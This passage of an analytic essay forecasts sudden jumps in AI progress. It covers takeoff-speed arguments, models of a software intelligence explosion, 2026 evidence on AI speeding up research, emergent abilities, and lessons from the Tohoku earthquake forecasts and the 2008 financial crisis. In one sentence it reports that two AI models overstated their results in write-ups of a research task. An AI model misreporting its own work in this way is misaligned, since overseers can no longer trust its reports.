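The 18% figure for twenty measures needs a similar correction because AI benchmarks aren't independent. The same few models set the records on most of them. If all twenty always jumped together, the chance of a jump would be 1%, the same as for one benchmark. The true figure is presumably between the two, so a forecaster should give a higher probability that "AI" will jump than that a single named benchmark will.

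Robust jumps of at least ten years' progress are only somewhat more common than those of at least a century's, with 20 in the collection compared with 14. Scaling up the yearly rate for century jumps by that ratio gives one measure about a 1.4% chance of a ten-year jump per decade. Including the doubtful cases raises the chance to about 6%. On the historical record alone, a near-zero forecast for a ten-year jump in one named measure of AI is reasonable.

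But measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous pace makes them look rarer in fast-moving fields. Explosives had taken a thousand years to double in power twice, so the atomic bomb's gain of about 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings, counted as thousands of years. On METR's time horizon measure, the same gain would take AI from one-hour tasks to tasks of about a working year in one step. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, it would count as only about six years, too few to qualify even as a moderate discontinuity. A low probability of a jump on this definition therefore doesn't rule out abrupt change in practice.

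### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano argues for continuous change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. If the task is worth a great deal, the slightly worse version is too, and companies will already have built and sold it. Large gaps between one system and the next survive only where few people are trying to close them. On this view, AI can still transform the economy very quickly, but weaker systems will already have changed it a good deal by the time the strongest arrive.

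Some historical jumps fit this account well. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, probably because nobody had much wanted such a gun before. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and served mainly to frighten Parisians. AI is far from neglected in this way. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

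In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same basic design, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Someone who had plotted brain size over the past few million years would not have predicted this. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction dies out, but if it triggers slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. A small improvement in AI could matter as much if it pushed the technology past a similar threshold.

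Christiano responds to the evolutionary argument by arguing that natural selection did not select for technological ability. Slightly better engineering skills were of little use to chimpanzees, so large gains in those skills could go unrealized until some other selection pressure happened to produce them. AI companies look for such gains and have strong reasons to take them early.

The atomic bomb is hard to reconcile with Christiano's argument, because it combined an enormous jump with one of the largest research programmes in history. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, and nobody could sell a weaker version of the bomb in the meantime. Heavy investment smooths progress when many small improvements are available, but it can't remove a jump that depends on a single new idea. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether powerful AI still needs such an idea. Progress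 since 2022 has mostly followed Christiano's pattern, with each generation of models attracting paying users before a better one replaced it. Yudkowsky's argument is about a threshold that AI may not have reached yet, so this history is only weak evidence against it, just as the Olympiad gold was only weak evidence for it.

### When AI does the research

Economists' models of research make Yudkowsky's threshold more precise. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens once AI does all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. But ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles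 when total research effort to date doubles.

If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just offset the extra difficulty, and software keeps doubling at a constant pace. If r is greater than 1, so that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, progress accelerates. If r is below 1, it slows down. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

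| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

None of these curves has a break. An r of 1.2 gives a noticeable acceleration that most people would not call a jump. With an r of 2, the ten doublings after those in the table would take less than three weeks, and anyone who checked once a month would see a single leap. But r would fall as software approached its physical limits, so no one expects the acceleration to continue indefinitely.

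The value of r is uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central estimate of about 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both slowing progress and explosive growth. It estimates about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The second outcome would put AI at least nine years ahead of trend, which would be close to a moderate discontinuity for outsiders who saw only the result.

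That 20% is far above the historical rate, but it applies only if AI takes over AI research completely. A forecaster who accepts the 20% and gives full automation a 50% chance in the next decade should put the combined probability at 10%. One who gives full automation a 5% chance should put it at 1%. Forecasters who agree about the feedback can therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold because they disagree about how likely full automation is.

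The main objection is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. They learn what works by training models, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If a quarter of a project's time goes to running experiments that can't be shortened, doing everything else instantly makes the project only four times faster. Supporters of the feedback model answer that good researchers choose better experiments and learn from smaller ones, so more thinking can partly replace computing power.

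In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, each was of little use without the other. These versions have opposite implications for a software explosion, and a decade of data from four companies is too little to determine which is right.

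More computing power could also produce a rapid takeoff without this feedback. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, describes a scenario in which models never get beyond human level but the number running at once grows tenfold a year, with no sudden jump. A thousand copies would become 100 million in five years, and the report treats a coordinated population of that size as a superintelligence. It also lists six obstacles that could prevent this scenario.

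### Evidence from 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at leading laboratories to provide some evidence about the feedback, but the results differed between laboratories. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people were still involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

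Over the same period, the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, The News International reports, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. If that share can double in five months while the overall rate of progress stays the same, writing code was probably not what limited progress at Google. This is consistent with the objection about computing power. Alternatively, the benefits may take longer than five months to appear.

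In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This is compatible with the October report, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making progress faster than before, especially if other sources of progress are yielding less. Kavukcuoglu was speaking just after the company had released four models in about five weeks, and he gave no new measurement of the pace of progress. The October report is better evidence, although a company also has reasons not to announce in a safety report that its research is accelerating.

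The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

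METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against the objection about computing power, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

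Doubling the pace of progress for a year puts AI one year ahead of its old trend, which is far less than a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. With unreleased models included, the data look like a steeper slope. The acceleration also surprised people who take fast takeoff seriously, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

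The future pace of progress depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed this threshold. But one doubling of the pace isn't enough to determine r. AI assistance could double the speed of research only once, or each improvement could bring on the next one sooner, and a year of data is consistent with both.

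Tests of what AI can do by itself give more support to the sceptics. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of inventiveness. This is one task, and models are improving quickly, but the result supports the researchers who expect good ideas to be harder to automate than experiments.

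Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations imply that models can complete tasks 33 times as long as those they completed with 80% success at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds that the length of tasks models could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Real research is messier than benchmark tasks with clear answers, and METR's estimate for Anthropic mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

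This evidence justifies a higher probability of acceleration than the record of past technologies suggests, because the feedback has probably begun at one leading company. It justifies a smaller increase for a ten-year jump, which would need full automation, a high r and enough computing power for experiments. Someone confident that all three conditions will be met soon should assign a probability well above the base rate, but the results at Google and in Epoch AI's test are good reasons to be less confident.

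### Scores that rise suddenly

Benchmark scores can make a jump look larger than it is. For example, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

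The discontinuity formula requires an earlier rate of progress, which a new benchmark doesn't have. The rate on the main FrontierMath benchmark, where the best score rose by about 36 points a year in the 13 months to the end of 2025, can serve as a rough substitute. The jump would be largest if one model had made the entire gain on Tier 4 after 14 months without progress. The formula would then give (97.6 − 5) ÷ 36 − 1.2, or about 1.4 years. The real figure must be smaller, because the models before GPT-6 Astra had collectively solved all but one of the problems.

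A benchmark like this could hardly have shown a larger discontinuity, because scores stop at 100%. Tier 4 could show a ten-year jump only if scores had previously risen by about eight points a year or less. Epoch AI has now declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer measure progress. A forecaster who relies on such benchmarks will almost never see a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, even if one happens.

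An older dispute concerned sudden rises in scores as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. Many readers took this as evidence that AI could acquire dangerous abilities without warning.

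Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. Much of the suddenness disappeared when they gave partial credit.

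This explained many cases, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) identified tasks on which models stayed at chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even under continuous scoring. The choice of metric can create the appearance of a jump, but some abilities do seem to have real thresholds. Neither finding establishes a discontinuity over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, an ability that emerged over a tenfold increase would have taken about a year and a half to do so.

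All-or-nothing scores are still worth forecasting, because many outcomes people care about, such as a finished proof, are all-or-nothing. But a forecaster who looks only at complete successes will see almost no progress until late. In the ten-digit example, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit has made most of its progress, but it gets all ten digits right only 11% of the time.

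## Earthquake forecasts and the large events they ruled out

Experts can unintentionally assign zero probability to a jump instead of a low one. For example, the 2011 earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan was far larger than anything in the official forecasts.

### How a zero gets into a hazard map

A seismic hazard map shows the level of shaking expected at each place over a period such as 50 years. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) describes how seismologists make one. They decide where earthquakes can happen, how often and how large, and choose a formula for how shaking weakens with distance. For each place, they then combine the shaking from all the earthquakes they have allowed for. If shaking above some level occurs once every T years on average, the chance of it in the next t years is 1 − e^(−t/T), so a 10% chance in 50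 years corresponds to an average interval of 475 years.

An earthquake forecast can implicitly assign zero probability to large earthquakes through its assumed maximum magnitude. Mapmakers often divide a fault into segments and assume that each one breaks separately, in earthquakes about as large as the biggest known there. If that maximum is magnitude 8, the calculation gives magnitude 9 earthquakes a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence can raise. Improving the other steps of the calculation doesn't help, because every map built on the same maximum leaves out the same earthquakes.

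### Tohoku

In March 2009, the Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee updated its forecasts for the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate sinks beneath northeastern Japan. In the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009), the committee gave these main forecasts:

| Area or type of earthquake | Expected magnitude | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
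| Northern Sanriku, largest earthquakes | about 8.0 | 0.2–10% |
| Along the trench, between the plates | about 8.2 | about 20% |
| Along the trench, inside the Pacific plate | about 8.2 | 4–7% |
| Southern Sanriku, near the trench | about 7.7 | 80–90% |
| Off Fukushima | about 7.4 | 7% or less |
| Off Ibaraki | 6.7–7.2 | 90% or more |
| Central Sanriku | no large earthquakes known | not estimated |

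The committee did consider that southern Sanriku might rupture together with the neighbouring area off Miyagi, but it expected such an earthquake to reach only about magnitude 8.0. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured five segments at once, including central Sanriku, which had no assigned probability. It released about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake. The tsunami went over ten-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

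The committee's chairman wrote in the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Ten Years After the 2011 off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2021) that before 2011 it had not been possible to evaluate magnitude 9 earthquakes. The committee had not concluded that they were impossible, but its forecasts in effect gave them no probability, and engineers used such forecasts to design sea walls and buildings.

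The committee warned that it had probably missed earthquakes from the 16th century and earlier, and it graded its confidence in each estimate from A to D. Several magnitude estimates received an A. But the grade depended on how many similar past earthquakes the committee knew of, so it could be high even when a much larger earthquake was missing from the record.

In 1980, seismologists noticed that the known magnitude 9 earthquakes had all occurred where young sea floor was sinking quickly. Tohoku did not fit that description, so the absence of such large earthquakes there seemed natural. The theory was based on very few cases, and it failed in 2004, when a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where it allowed for about magnitude 8. Researchers had also found deposits from a large tsunami that struck Tohoku in 869, and satellite measurements showed strain building up offshore. In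 2011, the hazard map still did not account for any of this evidence. In *The 2011 Tohoku-oki earthquake and the lessons learned from it*, Matsuzawa (2021) concludes that seismologists had "overlearned" from limited information.

According to Stein and colleagues, Japan's 2010 national map implied less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of the strong shaking that the Tohoku earthquake caused within two years. They accept that a map can miss an earthquake through bad luck, since events with a 0.1% chance occasionally happen. They also list other recent misses, including Wenchuan in 2008 and Haiti in 2010, but looking only at places where disasters have struck will make any set of maps look bad. The better reason to call the Tohoku forecast an error is that the forecasters' assumptions ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake.

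### What a short record hides

The Gutenberg–Richter law relates the size of earthquakes to their frequency:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or larger, a reflects how active the region is, and b, the slope, is usually close to 1. If b is exactly 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Suppose a region has an earthquake of magnitude 8 or larger once a century. Then N is 0.01 for magnitude 8 and a is 6. For magnitude 9, N is 0.001, so the region should have an earthquake that large or larger about once in a thousand years.

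A century of records from this region would contain no magnitude 9 earthquake about 90% of the time. Four centuries, roughly the period that the Japanese committee relied on, would contain none 67% of the time. Seismologists would need about 3,000 years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With a shorter record, the region's earthquakes could easily appear to stop a little above magnitude 8. The correct forecast for a magnitude 9 earthquake would be near zero for the next year, at 0.1%, and about 3% for the next 30 years.

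Short records can also exaggerate the danger. Stein and colleagues describe 10,000 simulated earthquake histories, each half as long as the average interval between earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. In 46% of them there was no such earthquake. Another 52% had exactly one, which made these earthquakes look twice as frequent as they were. Records this short contain half an earthquake on average, but each count must be a whole number, so the estimated rate is always too low or too high.

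The Gutenberg–Richter law cannot hold for earthquakes of unlimited size. Each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times the energy at a tenth of the frequency, so the total energy would grow without limit. Forecasters must therefore limit the largest sizes. A hard maximum gives every earthquake above it zero probability. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake: a surprise?*, prefer a taper, in which earthquakes above a "corner" magnitude become rare much faster than the law predicts but never impossible.

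Kagan and Jackson estimate the corner magnitude, above which earthquakes become rare much faster with size, from the movement of the plates, so they don't need to have seen a giant earthquake. The Pacific plate moves towards Japan by about eight centimetres a year, and earthquakes must account for whatever part of that movement doesn't happen through quiet sliding. Even if half of it was quiet sliding, the earthquakes off Tohoku from 1977 to 2010 had released only 18% of the remainder. Rare giant earthquakes could make up the shortfall, and the totals matched with a corner magnitude of about 9.3. Kagan and Jackson estimate that an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more strikes off Tohoku every 300 to 400 years, which implies a 7% to 10% chance in any 30 years.

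They conclude that the earthquake "should not have been a surprise", but this is easier to say in hindsight. In 1997, Kagan used plate motion to estimate an upper limit of magnitude 8.5 to 8.7, give or take 0.3, for such trenches. A higher estimate, 9.6, appeared in 2004. Their average interval of 350 years between earthquakes like Tohoku is also hard to reconcile with the historical record. If no comparable earthquake struck between 869 and 2011, the chance of such a long gap would be only about 4%. An earthquake in 1611 may have been as large, which would remove the difficulty, and other researchers have proposed intervals of up to 1,000 years. Even with a 1,000-year interval, the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years would have been about 3%.

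In November 2011, after the disaster, the committee counted magnitude 9-class earthquakes for the first time and put the chance of one along the trench at 30% within 30 years, as Segawa reported in *Researchers: 30% chance of magnitude-9 quake in 30 years*. This is at least three times what Kagan and Jackson's interval implies. The two figures may not cover exactly the same earthquakes, but going from no probability to 30% after one event looks like an overcorrection.

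In a later revision, the committee kept the chance of another magnitude 9 earthquake in the same area at almost zero, according to PreventionWeb's *High risk of powerful quake in northeastern Japan within 30 years*. It did raise the chance of a magnitude 7.9 earthquake off Miyagi from almost zero to 20%. Kagan and Jackson reject the usual argument that a great earthquake makes another unlikely by releasing the strain, because large earthquakes tend to cluster, sometimes in almost the same place.

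### Parkfield

Forecasters made the opposite error at Parkfield, a town on California's San Andreas fault, where they were too sure that an earthquake was coming soon. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there every 22 years on average, most recently in 1966. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* recounts that in 1985 an official US council approved an earthquake prediction for the first time. The forecasters were 95% confident that another earthquake of this size would strike Parkfield before 1993, but it didn't happen until September 2004.

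A much simpler model would have done better than the official 95% forecast. If earthquakes at Parkfield strike at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of one in the eight years from 1985 was only about 30%. The chance of no earthquake was therefore about 70% under the random model and 5% under the official forecast, so the outcome favours the random model by about 14 to one. The miss alone isn't conclusive, since a 95% forecast should fail one time in 20. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Jackson and Kagan, 2006) adds that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the one predicted, and that a simple random model could account for it.

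The Parkfield forecast's window ran for five years on either side of 1988. If the forecasters' uncertainty followed a normal curve, the forecast implied less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a gap as long as the 38 years that occurred. Under the random model, the chance of a gap at least that long is about 18%.

The errors at Tohoku and Parkfield both came from the idea that each stretch of fault has a characteristic earthquake, which repeats at a similar size and at fairly regular intervals. Japanese forecasters relied too heavily on the sizes being similar, and the Parkfield forecasters on the intervals being regular.

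### Testing forecasts before the event

Stein and colleagues complained that governments had adopted hazard maps without testing whether they worked. They proposed comparing each map with a simple alternative, such as one that assigns equal hazard across a region, and suspected that Japan's map would perform worse.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has organised prospective tests of earthquake forecasts, in which modellers submit their forecasts first and evaluators score them against later earthquakes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) contrasts these with retrospective tests, which use past earthquakes that the modellers may already know about. A pseudo-prospective test is a compromise, imitating a real forecast with past data. Only a prospective test fully prevents modellers from fitting their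 forecasts to the outcome.

*Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) found that no model reproduced the way earthquakes cluster in space, though models that included information about faults came closer. The best models also drew on more than a century of records. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018) likewise found that the best five-year models for Italy used faults and historical earthquakes. Some models that relied on the shorter record from modern instruments did badly.

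Prospective tests still provide little evidence about forecasts of the largest earthquakes. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* describes CSEP's tests of 24 models against nearly 600 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, 600 such earthquakes should include, on average, only about 0.06 of magnitude 7.95 or more. A model that wrongly ruled out magnitude 8 would therefore probably not score any worse for it.

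Some newer models don't forecast earthquake magnitudes. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) compared two neural-network models with ETAS, a standard model in which each earthquake can trigger others. Only ETAS forecast magnitudes, so it was the only one that could be scored on CSEP's magnitude test.

Hazard maps have done better in recent tests than Stein and colleagues feared in 2012. Maps from several countries seemed to predict stronger shaking than historical accounts describe. In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (2024), Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues traced much of the gap to the equations that convert such accounts into measurements. Stein, who took part in the study, now sees "no fundamental problem" with the maps, according to Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?*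 (2024). The finding is reassuring about the general level of predicted shaking, but it doesn't show that mapmakers have chosen the right maximum magnitudes.

### What carries over to AI

An AI forecaster can repeat the Tohoku error by capping the outcomes a model allows. If the forecaster limits AI's speed-up of research to a factor of three, the model assigns zero probability to a tenfold speed-up, whatever the forecaster believes. Forecasters can also consider better algorithms, more chips and automated research one at a time, as the mapmakers did with fault segments, and overlook the chance that all of them advance together. Parkfield is a warning against expecting a jump by a particular date because a few past advances seem to form a pattern.

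The Gutenberg–Richter law has no equivalent in AI. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of giant earthquakes from thousands of small ones because the same law covers a wide range of sizes. AI researchers have no agreed scale for the size of an advance and no long list of small jumps to extrapolate from. In AI Impacts' history of technology, jumps equal to a century or more of past progress were only somewhat rarer than jumps equal to a decade or more, but the project was looking for large jumps and probably missed many small ones.

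AI also lacks a counterpart to plate motion, which is steady and lets seismologists check their estimates independently. The supply of chips may limit AI progress, but researchers disagree about how much, and the pace of progress has already changed at least once.

The reasoning about short records does apply to AI. Suppose that AI has not had a ten-year jump since AlexNet in 2012. Kagan and Jackson tested their estimate for Tohoku by calculating how likely such a long gap would be. By the same calculation, if ten-year jumps happened at random once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in 14 years would still be about 6%. AI's recent history is therefore too short to justify a near-zero forecast for the next decade by itself. The justification has to come from the record of other technologies or from an argument about how AI advances.

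## Financial crises and recessions

Recessions happen far more often than great earthquakes, so they provide many more tests of how well experts forecast unusual events. Economists have missed most recessions a year ahead, and the models that banks and rating agencies used before 2008 assigned tiny probabilities to losses that then occurred. But many economists predicted an American recession for 2023 that did not happen, and investors put the chance of a stock-market crash at many times its historical frequency.

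### Recessions that economists missed

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. They checked when the consensus, the average of private economists' forecasts, first showed output falling.

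| Date of the forecast | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The five earliest successful forecasts were all for recessions in 2008 or later. In the April before each of the 70 earlier recessions, the consensus forecast was for growth. The International Monetary Fund did no better, and its errors correlated above 0.9 with those of the private economists.

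Economists could have missed these recessions without thinking them nearly impossible, because the consensus forecast is a single number for growth and doesn't include the probability of a bad year. In the April before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%. If an economist's uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, a forecast of 3% growth implies about a 12% chance that output will fall. That matches the actual frequency of recessions, so the economist could be perfectly calibrated and still never predict one.

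Looking only at recession years makes any forecaster seem too optimistic, and looking only at booms has the opposite effect. An and colleagues found that economists missed booms too. Even in December of a boom year, the consensus growth forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low.

The revisions are better evidence of a real error. When economists changed a forecast by one point between October and April, they typically changed it by about another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October. Forecasters who took in all the news at once would not show this pattern. In recession years, when they revised their forecasts faster, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

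Incentives may add to forecasters' caution. An and colleagues suggest that an economist may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by rightly predicting one. If an economist stays near the consensus and it is wrong, others will be wrong too. The researchers thought the missed booms were better evidence of a lack of information than of incentives, but economists could also have missed the booms because it was safer to stay near the consensus.

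### Losses that should never have happened

Banks' risk models did produce probabilities, but some were absurdly low. In August 2007, with a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund down 27% for the year, the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said that Goldman had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how long one would wait for a 25-standard-deviation loss if daily results followed a normal curve. The table compares these figures with those for the fat-tailed curve used earlier, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

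| Daily loss, in standard deviations | Average wait under a normal curve | Average wait under the fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 300 years |

The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so bad luck is not a serious explanation and the model must have been wrong. Dowd and colleagues add that even with fat tails, the probability would still be far too small to matter. That is true of some fat-tailed curves, but under this one a 25-standard-deviation day is about as rare as a great earthquake off Tohoku.

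But fat tails can't explain several such days in a row. If days were independent, even the fat-tailed curve would produce two consecutive losses of that size only about once in 20 million years. More likely, the standard deviation came from a calm period. If typical daily moves become ten times larger in a crisis, a loss of 25 "calm" standard deviations is only 2.5 of the new ones. A normal curve produces a loss that large about once in 160 trading days, and the large moves would cluster during the crisis.

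In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former trader Nassim Taleb uses an earlier case to argue that such losses are evidence against the model. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" (ten standard deviation) event. A loss that large is nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ times as likely under the fat-tailed curve in the table as under the normal curve. An observer who had favoured the normal curve by a million to one should therefore, after one such loss, favour the fat-tailed curve by more than 20 trillion to one.

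### Ratings of mortgage securities

Rating agencies stated their assumptions about mortgage securities explicitly enough to check. Banks created these securities by pooling large numbers of home loans and selling claims on the payments, called tranches. The lowest tranches absorbed losses first, so the agencies could give the highest ones their best rating, AAA, even when the loans were risky. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the default rates the agency Standard & Poor's assumed in June 2006 with the record of American subprime securities, which were backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit.

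| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share of 2005–2007 securities in default by July 2009 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 190 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 330 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

Every assumed rate in the table was a near-zero forecast based on a short, calm record. Standard & Poor's had scaled default rates for company bonds to fit the few defaults on asset-backed securities up to then. Large-scale subprime lending was also recent, and the United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression.

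The AAA securities held up much better than the others. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who found that AAA subprime securities had lost only 0.42% of their principal by the end of 2013. AAA securities made from prime loans, which went to safer borrowers, had lost 2.2%.

Much larger losses came from a second round of packaging. Banks gathered the middle tranches, mostly rated BBB, into new pools called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided these into tranches again, many of them rated AAA. The AAA tranches are safe only if the securities in the pool don't fail together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent,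 the chance of a loss is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, so the senior tranche is as likely to lose money as either bond.

Standard & Poor's and Moody's assumed correlations of about 0.3 between securities made from the same kind of loan, rather than treating defaults as independent. This looked cautious, because mortgage losses from 1995 to 2002 had shown a correlation of only 0.06. Around 2006, some specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages directly and got a correlation of about 0.8. MacKenzie reports that they knew their method was simplistic, had no responsibility for rating these CDOs, and never wrote the result up.

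Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 makes extreme outcomes far more likely. Suppose the simplest version of the agencies' models is applied to a very large pool of BBB securities, each with the assumed 0.488% chance of default. The chance that at least 56% of them default is less than one in a million with a correlation of 0.3, and about one in 650 with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation therefore accounts for much of the error, but one in 650 is still so low that the individual default rates were probably wrong too.

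The agencies also had one group rate the mortgage securities and another rate the CDOs, and each group gave credit for diversification. But the first round of pooling had already removed most of the risk that diversification can remove, and the remaining risk was largely that of a nationwide housing slump.

The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a financial reason not to look too closely. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from middle tranches unprofitable. But MacKenzie doubts that fees alone explain the choice of 0.3, because few people at the time saw how much depended on it. In *Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) also name models that neglected economy-wide correlation as a main cause. They think banks' shopping around for generous ratings mattered less, because two or three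 agencies had rated more than 80% of the tranches.

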